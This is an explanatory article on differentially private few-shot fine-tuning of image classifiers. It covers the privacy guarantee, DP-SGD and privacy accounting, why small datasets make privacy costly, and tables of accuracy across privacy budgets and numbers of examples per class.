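# Privacy budget and accuracy in differentially private few-shot fine-tuning of vision models

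## Differential privacy and fine-tuning: the background

Differentially private fine-tuning adapts an existing image classifier to a sensitive set of images while limiting what the finished model can reveal about any one of them. Most developers of image classifiers start with a large network that someone else has trained on millions of public images, then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of their own task. Fine-tuning can work with very little data, so it appeals to people who have few examples, such as hospitals that treat rare conditions.

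Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, describe a small hospital that fine-tunes a public vision transformer (a common type of image network) to classify lung-cancer X-rays. Suppose such a clinic has 40 labelled scans for each of five conditions, 200 in all, and wants to share its classifier with other clinics. It would send them only the network's parameters, not the images. But training adjusts those parameters to classify the 200 scans correctly, and with so few examples a large network usually fits every one. Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, found that models fine-tuned on a few examples without differential privacy generally reach 100% accuracy on their own training images.

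Because of that close fit, the model tends to be more confident about a scan from its training set than about a new scan from a similar patient. In a membership inference attack, someone who holds a copy of a patient's scan runs it through the classifier and checks the confidence. An unusually high value suggests that the clinic trained on the scan, and therefore that the patient was treated there for one of the five conditions. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on a more serious attack, in which a powerful attacker reconstructed training images from an image classifier.

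### The guarantee

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy in 2006 as a way to publish statistics about a database without exposing the people in it. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, and in March 2025 the US standards agency NIST issued *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues.

The protection comes from randomness, which Ted's *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* explains with a survey on illegal drug use. Each participant tosses a coin in secret. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and answer yes or no according to the second toss. A drug user then answers yes 75% of the time and anyone else 25%. A yes is three times as likely from a user as from a non-user, so it is some evidence of drug use but far from proof. With a thousand answers,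 the surveyor can still estimate how common drug use is.

Private training follows the same idea. Training is random, so the clinic's 200 scans determine a probability distribution over models rather than a single model. Removing one scan shifts this distribution, and differential privacy limits how far it can shift.

Formally, call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if one is a copy of the other with a single example added or removed. A randomized training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours in either order and every set E of possible finished models,

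Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

The parameter ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a lower value means more privacy. The parameter δ (delta) is a small additive slack, often near one over the dataset size. If both are zero, the finished model could not depend on the data at all. Training without differential privacy is called "non-private" and written ε = ∞.

Two details of the definition affect how much protection a given epsilon provides. First, some researchers define neighbours by replacing one example with another instead of adding or removing one. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to the field, calls a replace-one guarantee roughly twice as strong at the same epsilon, since a replacement is a removal plus an addition. Second, an "example" here is one image, and a patient may have several. For a group of k images, the budget becomes k times epsilon, and delta grows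 by more than a factor of k. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) recommends as a benchmark a chest X-ray collection with 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, an average of between three and four each. If a model is trained at epsilon = 2 on a set that includes four scans of one patient, the guarantee for that patient is only epsilon = 8.

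Ignoring delta, the factor e^ε is about 2.7 at epsilon = 1, so no outcome of training can be more than 2.7 times as likely with a given scan in the dataset as without it. At epsilon = 8 the factor is about 2,981. In *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Kulynych and Honkela (2026) describe the same factor as a cap on the ratio between an attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags). If an attack flags one in a thousand non-members, it can flag at most 2.7 in a thousand members at epsilon = 1. At epsilon = 8 the upper limit on the true-positive rate is above 100%, so it doesn't constrain the attack. If half the candidates are members, at most 73% of the attacker's accusations can be right at epsilon = 1, and at most 99.97% at epsilon = 8.

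The factor also limits how much an attacker's confidence can change. An attacker who is initially 10% sure that a patient's scan was in the training set can become at most 23% sure at epsilon = 1. Ted calculates that this limit rises to 94% at epsilon = 5, and the same calculation gives 99.7% at epsilon = 8.

The algorithm people actually use protects training data better than this reading suggests, so an epsilon of 8, at which much of the literature reports results, is not close to worthless. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) took the settings of one private training run from De and colleagues and computed exactly how well the best possible attack against it could do. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the attacker identifies at most 61% of the training set's members, whereas the run's single (ε, δ) pair,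 taken alone, would have allowed 99.95%. Kulynych explains in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!* that the gap arises because one training run satisfies infinitely many (ε, δ) pairs at once, and any attack has to stay within all of them. Even so, identifying 61% of members at a 10% false-positive rate is a real leak, and it would be a mistake to treat an epsilon of 8 as strong protection.

Two properties make the definition convenient to use. The first, post-processing, means that anything computed from a private output without going back to the private data has the same guarantee, so the clinic can publish its model and let others compress or query it without weakening the guarantee. The second, composition, means that several private procedures run on the same data are also private together, with a total budget that is at most the sum of their individual budgets.

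### One step of DP-SGD

In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) make neural networks private by controlling the influence of each example during training. They explain that adding noise to the final parameters after ordinary training would not work, because nobody has a useful bound on how much those parameters depend on one training example, and noise large enough for the worst case would make the model useless. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, is a variant of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. Stochastic gradient descent repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, works out which change to the parameters would reduce the error on them, and makes a small change in that direction.

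With the clinic's 200 scans and an average batch size of 50, Poisson sampling includes each scan in a step's batch independently with probability 50/200, or 0.25. The batch size therefore varies, and might be 44 at one step and 57 at another. A given scan is absent from about three steps in four, and an attacker cannot tell which ones, so each step reveals less about it than a step on the full dataset would.

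Next the computer calculates a separate gradient for each scan in the batch. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per trainable parameter, that describes how the error on that scan would respond to a small change in each parameter. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient over the batch, but DP-SGD needs the individual gradients because it clips each one separately. If a gradient's length (its Euclidean norm) exceeds a fixed clipping bound R, DP-SGD scales it down to length R; otherwise it leaves the gradient unchanged. Adding or removing one scan can then change the sum of the clipped gradients by at most R.

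Then comes the noise. To every entry of the sum the algorithm adds an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σR, where σ is the noise multiplier. It divides the result by the average batch size B and updates the parameters w with a step size η:

w ← w − (η/B) · [ Σ clip(gᵢ) + σR·z ],

where the sum runs over the scans in the batch, gᵢ is the gradient of scan i, and z is a vector of standard normal random numbers. The largest possible contribution of one scan and the size of the noise both scale with R, so their ratio, and with it the privacy of the step, depends on σ alone.

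The privacy argument does not require plain gradient descent. Any further use of the noisy sum of clipped gradients preserves the privacy guarantee, because it is post-processing. DP-Adam passes this sum to Adam, a popular optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

This protection holds even against a powerful attacker. Abadi and colleagues allow for one who knows the training procedure, has the model's parameters and controls some or even all of the other training examples. De and colleagues point out that the analysis also covers every intermediate model, so the clinic could publish the model after each step without using more of its privacy budget.

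### From a target budget to a noise level

Training takes hundreds or thousands of such steps, and each one uses the private data again. A privacy accountant is a program that computes an upper bound on epsilon for the whole run from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q (0.25 for the clinic), the number of steps T and the chosen delta.

Adding up the budgets of the individual steps gives a valid but very loose bound on the total privacy loss. Privacy loss is the logarithm of how much more likely an observed output is with the example than without it. Since the noise is random, the loss at each step is random too. It is often small and sometimes negative, so over thousands of steps the total almost never comes near the sum of the worst cases. Abadi and colleagues' accountant tracks the moments of this loss (averages that describe the shape of its distribution, including how heavy the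 tails are). Bounds on the logarithms of these moments add from step to step, and a standard inequality converts the totals into an (ε, δ) pair.

For a run with σ = 4, a sampling rate of 1%, 10,000 steps and a delta of 0.00001, the best general composition theorem of the time gave an epsilon of about 9.34, while the new accountant gave 1.26. The difference comes entirely from a better proof, since the training run and its noise are the same. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore warn that a tighter accountant can create the illusion of a better training method, and they ask researchers to state which accountant they used.

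In practice people use the accountant in reverse. The clinic decides on a target epsilon and delta, picks a sampling rate and a number of steps, and lets the software search for the smallest noise multiplier that keeps the total within the target. With those choices made, σ is no longer free. Abadi and colleagues' main theorem shows how it moves. Up to a constant, and for epsilon below a limit that depends on q and T, it is enough to choose

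σ ≥ q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / ε.

Halving epsilon doubles the required noise, as does quadrupling the number of steps or doubling the sampling rate. Longer training and larger batches might each help the model, but they also require more noise at every step.

Tobaben and colleagues set the noise multiplier in this way with Opacus, an open-source library, and computed their budgets with a Rényi accountant, which is closely related to Abadi's. More recent accountants numerically approximate the entire privacy loss distribution, and Gomez and colleagues treat the results as exact up to rounding. However, Sarwate and colleagues note that many implementations shuffle the data and go through it in order, because this is easier to program, and then report an epsilon from an accountant that assumes Poisson sampling. The reported epsilon is therefore for a slightly different algorithm from the one that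 produced the model.

### Backbone, head and the public data

An image classifier of this kind has two parts. The backbone is a large network that turns an image into a feature vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers summarising its contents. The head is a single linear layer that turns this vector into a score for each class. Tobaben and colleagues use two pretrained backbones, a ResNet-50 with 23.5 million parameters and a vision transformer, ViT-B, with 85.8 million. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The head has to be new because the clinic's five conditions are not among the pretraining classes, and its weights all start at zero.

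The number of shots, S, is the number of labelled private examples per class. A dataset with C classes has N = C × S examples, so the clinic, with S = 40 and C = 5, has N = 200. "Few-shot" has no sharp limit; Tobaben and colleagues test values of S from single digits to 500.

The experiments repeatedly use three fine-tuning options, which differ in how much of the network they train. *Head* trains only the final linear classifier and leaves the backbone frozen. *FiLM* trains the head and a small adapter consisting of the scale and offset parameters in the backbone's normalization layers. *All* trains every parameter of the backbone and the head.

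Many older image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each image's activations using averages over the whole batch. Each image then affects the gradients of all the others, so clipping no longer bounds its influence. Private fine-tuning therefore uses backbones with group or layer normalization, which normalize each image separately.

The privacy guarantee covers the fine-tuning data and nothing else. Pretraining happens without clipping or noise, on the assumption that the pretraining images are public, meaning that nobody in them needs this protection. For photographs collected from the web that is partly a legal and ethical judgement, and Mokhtari and colleagues allow that in some deployments it will rule out the large uncurated collections. There is a technical condition as well. The two datasets must not overlap, since an image in both has already influenced the backbone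 with no protection at all, and the guarantee breaks down, as Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues (2022), in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Differentially Private Image Classification*, stress. The condition is easy to violate by accident. De and colleagues discovered that they had removed from their pretraining data the near-copies of ImageNet's validation images but not those of its training images, and had to repeat their experiments. (Several results improved, probably because the cleaning also removed low-quality pictures.)

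Nearly all of this research only simulates private data. For example, researchers treat ImageNet, a public benchmark, as sensitive to measure how much protecting it reduces accuracy. Some of the data described as "public" are not publicly available, such as the JFT datasets behind many of the best results, which are internal to Google.

### Large datasets by 2022

Pretraining made private training much more accurate. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, De and colleagues reached 32.4% accuracy at epsilon = 8 when they trained from scratch. When they started from a stronger network pretrained on four billion JFT images, they reached 86.7%, compared with 88.5% for the same pretrained network without privacy. Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues reached 81.7% at privacy budgets between 4 and 10 with a single update of the last layer. Later that year, in *Differentially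 Private Image Classification from Features*, Mehta, Krichene and colleagues (2022) also trained only the last layer, but used optimization methods that draw on more information than the gradient, and closed most of the remaining gap between private and non-private accuracy. The table gives the best private and non-private accuracies in the two papers for several datasets. Places-365 contains images of scenes, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs of everyday things.

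| Source | Private dataset | Images per class | Epsilon | Private accuracy | Non-private accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues | ImageNet | about 1,300 | 8 | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| De and colleagues | Places-365 | about 4,900 | 8 | 55.1% | 57.0% |
| Mehta and colleagues | ImageNet | about 1,300 | 8 | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Mehta and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 1 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Mehta and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 500 | 1 | 88.1% | 90.6% |

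Every dataset in the table has hundreds or thousands of images per class, and the images look much like the pretraining data. A clinic has fewer images per class, and they look less like the pretraining data. When Tobaben and colleagues began their study, the closest earlier work on few-shot private fine-tuning had tested one small backbone, pretrained on a small dataset, on only a few tasks. Expectations for the smallest datasets remain low. When Mokhtari and colleagues chose medical benchmarks for the field in 2026, they left out most public collections of retinal photographs because these have fewer than 100 images each, which they considered too few for differential privacy to work well.

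## Why few examples make privacy expensive

Private training needs enough noise to hide any single example, and the amount needed is the same whether a class has ten examples or ten thousand. A model learns about a class from all of its examples together, so it can learn more when there are more of them. When there are few, the noise is large compared with what the model can learn from them.

### Noisy class means

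The simplest private classifier shows how large the effect of noise is when there are few examples. It uses a frozen backbone and scales every feature vector to length 1. For each class, it adds up the feature vectors of the S training images, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the sum, and divides by S to get a noisy mean. It assigns a new image to the class whose noisy mean has the largest inner product with the image's feature vector. *Differentially Private Prototypes for Imbalanced Transfer Learning* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier of this kind.

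Adding or removing one image changes the sum for its own class by a vector of length 1 and leaves the other sums unchanged. The full list of C sums therefore moves by at most 1, so one noise level protects every class, and the clinic does not have to split its privacy budget among its five conditions. It must, however, fix the list of conditions in advance. If it took the list from its data, a condition that only one patient had would reveal that patient's presence in the data, however much noise the clinic added to the sums (Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues, 2024, *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning*).

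For budgets below 1, the textbook formula for the noise is

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

At epsilon = 1 and delta = 0.00001, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 4.84 in every direction. It hides a single image's contribution well, because that is a vector of length 1. But it also hides much of the sum of ten images' contributions, which has length 10 at most.

After division by S, the noise in each class score has standard deviation σ/S. The choice between two classes depends on the difference between their scores, where the noise has standard deviation √2 · σ/S. That is about 0.69 with 10 shots and 0.07 with 100. Suppose that without noise the correct class would score 0.7 and its rival 0.5. With 10 shots, the standard deviation is more than three times this 0.2 margin, and the noise puts the wrong class ahead 39% of the time, compared with about 0.2% with 100 shots.

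An epsilon of 1 is at the edge of the formula's range (Mokhtari and colleagues also state it only for values between 0 and 1), and the formula adds more noise than necessary. Balle and Wang (2018) derived an exact condition in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*. Solving it numerically gives the smallest sufficient σ at any epsilon. At epsilon = 1, this σ is about 3.73, which lowers the 39% to 35%. The table uses the exact values.

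| Shots | Epsilon = 1 | Epsilon = 2 | Epsilon = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 36% | 12% |
| 10 | 35% | 24% | 0.9% |
| 40 | 6% | 0.2% | below 0.01% |
| 100 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

*Chance that privacy noise reverses a margin of 0.2 between two classes, at a delta of 0.00001.*

### More classes and longer feature vectors

With more than two classes, each rival's score carries its own noise, and an error occurs if any one rival scores higher than the correct class. At epsilon = 1 and 40 shots, if the correct class leads every rival by 0.2, the error rate is 6% with two classes, 18% with the clinic's five, 28% with ten and 63% with a hundred. In practice most rivals are further behind than the closest one, so real accuracy losses should be smaller. The number of shots needed to keep errors rare also rises only slowly with the number of classes, because the largest of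 M independent standard normal draws is on average at most √(2 ln M), which is 2.1 for ten draws and 3.7 for a thousand.

Using feature vectors with more entries does not increase the noise in the classifier's scores. Each entry of a class sum gets its own noise, so with d entries the noise vector has a length of about σ√d. For a thousand entries and σ = 3.73 that is about 118, while the sum of ten images' feature vectors has a length of at most 10. But the classifier computes each score as an inner product with a test vector of length 1, so only the noise in that vector's direction affects the score. That noise has standard deviation σ for any d.

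Higher dimension can still reduce accuracy by shrinking the margin. If images of the same class differ in many directions, scaling each feature vector to length 1 leaves a smaller component in the direction that identifies the class. *Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the error bound for a private linear classifier does not depend on dimension if the features of each class lie close enough to a single point.

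### The same argument for DP-SGD

Training a head with DP-SGD starts with almost the same calculation. The head's weights begin at zero, so at first it gives every class probability 1/C. A gradient step on the full dataset then moves each class's weights in the direction of that class's feature sum minus 1/C times the feature sum over all images. The subtracted term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest. After one noisy step, the head is therefore a noisy class-mean classifier.

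With a clipping bound R and an average batch size B, each entry of the averaged gradient at every later step has noise of σR/B, while the averaged gradient has a length of at most about R. A larger batch reduces this noise but also requires a larger σ. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) proved in *Subsampling is not Magic* that over many steps these two effects cancel, so the privacy noise in the averaged gradient approaches what it would be if every step used the full dataset. (Large batches still help by reducing the randomness that comes from picking a batch.) For a given budget and number of steps, the clinic therefore cannot reduce the noise below σR/N, where σ is the value required for full-dataset steps and the dataset size N is only 200.

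Each class's contribution to the averaged gradient, relative to the noise, depends on the number of examples per class, S, rather than the total number, N. Doubling the number of classes at fixed S doubles N and halves the noise in the averaged gradient, but it also halves each class's share of the examples and therefore its contribution to the average.

The required σ also grows with the square root of the number of steps, because each step gives an attacker more noisy information about the same data. Gaussian differential privacy measures a step's leakage by a number μ. Deciding whether a given example was present is as hard as deciding whether a single draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. A step on the full dataset has μ = 1/σ. *Identification, Amplification and Measurement* (2022) gives the rule that two steps with values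 μ₁ and μ₂ have a combined value of √(μ₁² + μ₂²), so T full-dataset steps with the same σ have a total of √T/σ. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that if σ stays fixed, this total grows without limit and the protection eventually disappears. Räisä and colleagues proved that σ² must still grow at least in proportion to the number of steps when each step uses a sampled batch.

For 100 steps on the full dataset at epsilon = 1 (and the same delta as before), σ has to be about 37. Averaged over the clinic's 200 scans, this puts noise of 0.19 R in every entry of a gradient whose length is at most R. The noise does not average out over the run. If the true gradient were the same at every step, the signal after 100 steps would be 100 times as large as after one. The total noise would also be 100 times as large, because each step's noise is 10 times as large as in a one-step run and adding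 100 independent draws multiplies it by another 10. The signal-to-noise ratio would therefore be the same as for a single release. Extra steps help only if the gradient changes usefully along the way, for example by concentrating on images that the model still gets wrong.

### The product of epsilon and shots

With the textbook formula, the noise in the difference between two scores is

√2 · σ/S = 2 √(ln(1.25/δ)) / (ε · S).

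Delta has little effect because it is inside a logarithm and a square root. For a fixed margin, the damage therefore depends mainly on ε × S, so halving ε should do about as much harm as halving the number of examples per class. In the table, the error is 35% with 10 shots at ε = 1 and 36% with 5 shots at ε = 2.

The rule becomes less accurate at larger budgets. Balle and Wang showed that beyond small values of ε, the necessary noise falls more slowly than 1/ε, and for large values no faster than 1/√ε. Raising ε from 1 to 8 reduces the exact σ from 3.73 to 0.60, a factor of 6.2 rather than 8. That is why, in the table, 5 shots at ε = 8 give an error of 12% while 40 shots at ε = 1 give 6%, even though the product of shots and ε is 40 in both cases.

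The choice of delta also complicates comparisons between datasets of different sizes. Tobaben and colleagues set delta to one over the dataset size, so their smaller datasets have a larger delta and a weaker guarantee. For the clinic's 200 scans, this delta is 0.005, and the σ needed for epsilon = 1 drops from 3.73 to 2.10. Small datasets therefore lose less accuracy than they would with a smaller delta, but they get weaker privacy.

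The product ε × S matters for other private methods too. Wahdany and colleagues note that group privacy limits how much any private algorithm can learn from a small set of examples. Suppose a condition could look one of two ways on a scan, A or B, and only the clinic's S scans of it show which. A useful model should assign an A-type scan to this condition at least 90% of the time if the condition looks like A, and at most 10% of the time if it looks like B. Turning one dataset into the other takes S removals and S additions, which, ignoring delta, can make an outcome at most e^(2εS) times as likely. Going from 10% to 90% takes a factor of 9, so ε × S must be at least 1.1. At epsilon = 0.1, any method therefore needs at least 11 examples per class. At epsilon = 1, the minimum is only two, far fewer than the dozens that noisy means need, which leaves plenty of room in principle for better methods.

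### Error that privacy does not cause

A classifier trained on ten images per class makes mistakes even without privacy noise, because the mean of ten images is only an estimate of the mean of the whole class. This sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of examples per class, while privacy noise shrinks in proportion to 1/S. Quadrupling S therefore halves the sampling error and cuts the privacy noise to a quarter.

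Wang and colleagues' error bound has the same two parts. For two classes and n training examples in total, it has the form

error ≤ exp(−a · n²ρ) + exp(−b · n),

where a and b depend on how tightly the features of each class cluster, and ρ is another measure of the privacy budget, roughly proportional to ε² when the budget is small. The first term comes from privacy and depends on (n × ε)². The second does not involve the budget at all.

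Whether privacy noise or sampling error is larger depends on epsilon and on the features. Suppose that, within a class, the training images' scores against a given test image have a standard deviation of 0.1. At epsilon = 1 and 10 shots, the privacy noise in a class score is 0.37 and the sampling error is 0.03. The two become equal at about 1,400 shots. At epsilon = 8 they are equal at 36 shots, and beyond that point most of the remaining error does not come from privacy noise. This fits the results on large datasets, where private and non-private accuracy are nearly the same.

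The prediction about ε × S therefore applies to the accuracy gap between a private and a non-private model trained on the same number of shots, not to accuracy itself, since a model with 5 shots and a large privacy budget still has only 5 shots to learn from. Tobaben and colleagues tested the prediction experimentally and found that private accuracy was poor at 10 shots or fewer and, on the easier datasets, close to non-private accuracy at around 100.

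### How little noise could be enough

Tighter accounting reduces the noise that a given epsilon requires, but only up to a point. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved a limit by constructing an attack on one pass through a shuffled dataset split into M batches, with M at least 2, so that each example appears in exactly one batch. The attacker sees every noisy update and knows what all the other examples contributed. Subtracting those contributions leaves M noisy numbers, one of which is higher by 1/σ noise standard deviations if the target example was in the dataset. The attacker looks at the largest number, which would rarely be far above √(2 ln M) from noise alone. If σ is below 1/√(2 ln M), the shift is large enough for the attacker to do substantially better than guessing.

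This threshold depends on the size of the dataset only through the number of batches, so it also applies to small datasets. If the clinic splits its 200 scans into four batches of 50, the threshold is 0.60. For ImageNet in batches of 256, Ertan and van Dijk put it at about 0.24. After averaging over the batch, noise at the threshold is about 13 times as large for the clinic as for ImageNet. With only four batches, the attack is somewhat weaker than the theorem implies, because the theorem leaves out a correction that matters only when there are few batches. With the correction included, if the noise is below the threshold, the attacker's false-positive and false-negative rates for the clinic add up to at most 0.67, compared with 1 for guessing.

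For a small dataset, the result mainly confirms that some of the noise is unavoidable. With noise at the clinic's threshold, a single pass already satisfies an epsilon of about 8, and training with less noise would expose patients to a real attack, no matter how the privacy loss is calculated. The result matters little for stronger guarantees, since an epsilon of 1 needs at least three times as much noise. It also does not cover training on the full dataset at every step or the single release of class means, because both have M = 1. The accompanying experiments are a poor guide to few-shot fine-tuning. In one experiment, DP-SGD with noise at the threshold reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 80.1% to 40.4% after ten passes, but the training set had 50,000 images and the network was not pretrained.

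## Accuracy at different budgets and numbers of examples

Varying both epsilon and the number of shots can test whether the accuracy lost to privacy depends mainly on their product. The most thorough experiment of this kind is still the 2023 study by Tobaben and colleagues.

### The experiment

The study covers two backbones (ResNet-50 and ViT-B), the three choices of trainable layers (Head, FiLM and All) and three datasets. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of everyday photographs, CIFAR-100 has a hundred, and SVHN consists of photographed digits, which look much less like the pretraining images. Tobaben and colleagues used eight values of S (1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 250 and 500) and five budgets (1, 2, 4, 8 and ∞). They ran each of the 720 combinations with three random seeds.

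For each combination, they drew S images per class from the training set as the private data. They held out 30% of these images and trained on the other 70% with 20 different hyperparameter settings. An automatic search used the results so far to choose the next settings, varying the number of passes through the data (1 to 200), the learning rate, the batch size (10 to the whole dataset) and the clipping bound (0.2 to 10). They then trained a model on all the private images with the best settings and measured its accuracy on the full test set. The private models used DP-Adam, and the non-private ones used ordinary Adam or, for All, stochastic gradient descent.

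The private results look slightly better than they would under strict accounting, for two reasons. The reported epsilon covers only the final training run, although all 20 trials used the private images. Delta is also set to one over the dataset size, which makes it very large for the smallest datasets, such as 0.1 for CIFAR-10 with one image per class.

### The shape of the curves

The table gives test accuracy for ViT-B with FiLM. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

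| Dataset and epsilon | S = 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 10.3 | 15.0 | 23.8 | 57.7 | 81.9 | 89.6 | 95.5 | 96.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 11.4 | 21.5 | 37.5 | 74.5 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 96.1 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 13.3 | 37.7 | 58.6 | 82.8 | 93.1 | 94.4 | 96.9 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 16.4 | 51.4 | 71.5 | 89.4 | 94.6 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ∞ | 67.0 | 92.1 | 95.3 | 97.2 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
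| CIFAR-100, 1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 22.4 | 53.5 | 71.6 | 84.9 | 89.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 2 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 15.5 | 51.4 | 69.1 | 82.4 | 89.1 | 90.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 4 | 1.6 | 11.2 | 35.3 | 66.2 | 82.0 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 2.7 | 25.6 | 53.3 | 77.6 | 83.6 | 88.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ∞ | 42.1 | 79.1 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 91.9 | 90.9 |

*Test accuracy in percent, mean of three runs, from the results of Tobaben and colleagues.*

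At epsilon = 1, accuracy on CIFAR-100 barely rises at first, reaching only 5.1% with 10 images per class. It then climbs steeply, gaining 31 points between 25 and 50 images per class, and levels off after 100. At 500, it is 1.5 points below that of the non-private model trained on the same images. Non-private accuracy rises quickly from the start, reaching 42.1% with one image per class and 84.2% with 10.

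With a larger budget, accuracy starts to rise steeply at fewer shots (images per class). At epsilon = 8, CIFAR-100 accuracy is already 25.6% at five shots and 77.6% at 25. The benefit of a larger budget therefore depends on the number of shots. Raising epsilon from 1 to 8 adds 1.4 percentage points at one shot, 55 at 25 shots and 3 at 500 shots.

The imaginary clinic, with 40 scans per condition, is in the range where the choice of privacy budget matters. On CIFAR-10, the same change of budget changes accuracy by 32 points at 25 shots and 13 points at 50. The clinic couldn't use this table to predict its own accuracy, because X-rays resemble the pretraining images much less than CIFAR photographs do. On SVHN, accuracy starts to rise steeply only at a much higher number of shots.

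The results for one image per class deserve less weight than the others. With only one image per class, the images held out for tuning belong to classes that the trial models never trained on, so accuracy on those images was no useful guide to choosing settings. Better tuning would probably still leave these private models inaccurate, because privacy requires masking the influence of any single image, and here that image is all the dataset contains about its class.

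### How reliable the individual numbers are

Tobaben and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval over the three runs, and some of these intervals are very wide. Training all of ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with ten shots at epsilon = 2 gave an accuracy of 24.8% ± 24.0. ResNet-50, trained the same way but at epsilon = 8, reached 28.0% ± 35.9, an interval that extends below zero. Some runs probably learned to classify fairly well while others stayed near random guessing. The widest intervals are mostly on the steep part of the curves, and the very widest come from training all parameters. FiLM is steadier, and its widest interval in the table is ±10.9, for CIFAR-10 with five shots at epsilon = 8. With 500 shots, no private CIFAR-10 result has an interval wider than ±0.6.

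Hyperparameter tuning adds another source of error. With ten shots on CIFAR-10, the search compares settings on 30 held-out images. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its measured accuracy on 30 images has a standard error of about 9 points, so a poor setting can easily score higher than a good one.

The study happens to contain a test of how much this matters. CIFAR-100 is also part of VTAB-1k, a benchmark of 19 datasets with 1,000 training images each, on which Tobaben and colleagues ran a separate set of experiments. For CIFAR-100, 1,000 images means about ten per class, so this nearly repeats the ten-shot column. With FiLM the two sets of results agree well:

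| | Epsilon = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-shot experiment | 5.1 | 15.5 | 35.3 | 53.3 | 84.2 |
| VTAB-1k experiment | 7.1 | 17.4 | 35.4 | 52.9 | 83.8 |

With all parameters trainable, the ten-shot and VTAB-1k experiments disagree badly at epsilon = 8, with accuracies of 18.8% ± 2.9 and 36.2% ± 4.0 respectively. The ten-shot accuracy is also lower than the 24.3% from the same experiment at epsilon = 4, even though a larger budget requires less noise. Since the interval is narrow, whatever went wrong affected all three runs, and an unlucky hyperparameter search seems the most plausible cause. The general shape of the curves is reliable, but a difference of a few points between two cells may mean nothing, and when all parameters are trainable, even a large difference may be due to chance in tuning.

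Nobody appears to have repeated the whole grid since. A single cell wouldn't be hard to repeat, because Tobaben, Shysheya and Bronskill published code with command-line options for the backbone, trainable layers, shots, budget and seed. Repeating the full grid would be harder, because training all parameters on CIFAR-100 with 500 shots took over 700 GPU hours for one configuration. The benchmarks that Mokhtari and colleagues proposed in 2026 fix epsilon at 1, 3, 5 and 8, but they use whole datasets, the smallest of which has 35,126 training images.

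Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide the closest extension in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*. They kept the FiLM and DP-Adam set-up but fixed delta at 0.00001 and replaced the 20-trial search with a systematic grid of learning rates, batch sizes and clipping bounds. Some of their experiments use ViT-Tiny, which has about 5 million parameters. Fine-tuned on the full CIFAR-100 training set, with 500 images per class, it reached 78.6% accuracy at epsilon = 0.5, 81.5% at epsilon = 1 and 84.7% at epsilon = 8. Going from epsilon = 1 to 8 raised accuracy by 3.2 points, close to the 2.9 points for the much larger ViT-B, so the plateau at 500 shots doesn't seem to depend on one backbone or one tuning method.

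The number of images per class at which the plateau begins applies less well to other datasets. Rehn and colleagues also trained ViT-Tiny on SUN397, which has about 87,000 photographs of 397 kinds of scene. The model's accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 43.0% at epsilon = 0.5, 53.6% at epsilon = 1 and 66.0% at epsilon = 8. SUN397 has about 220 images per class on average, which would be close to the plateau on CIFAR-100, yet a budget of 1 still lowers accuracy by at least 12 points. The classes are also very uneven in size, so many have fewer images than this average.

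### Testing the product of epsilon and shots

The CIFAR-100 results directly test the prediction that halving the privacy budget lowers accuracy about as much as halving the number of shots. FiLM reaches 82.4% accuracy with 100 shots at epsilon = 2. Halving the budget lowers this to 71.6%, and halving the shots lowers it to 69.1%.

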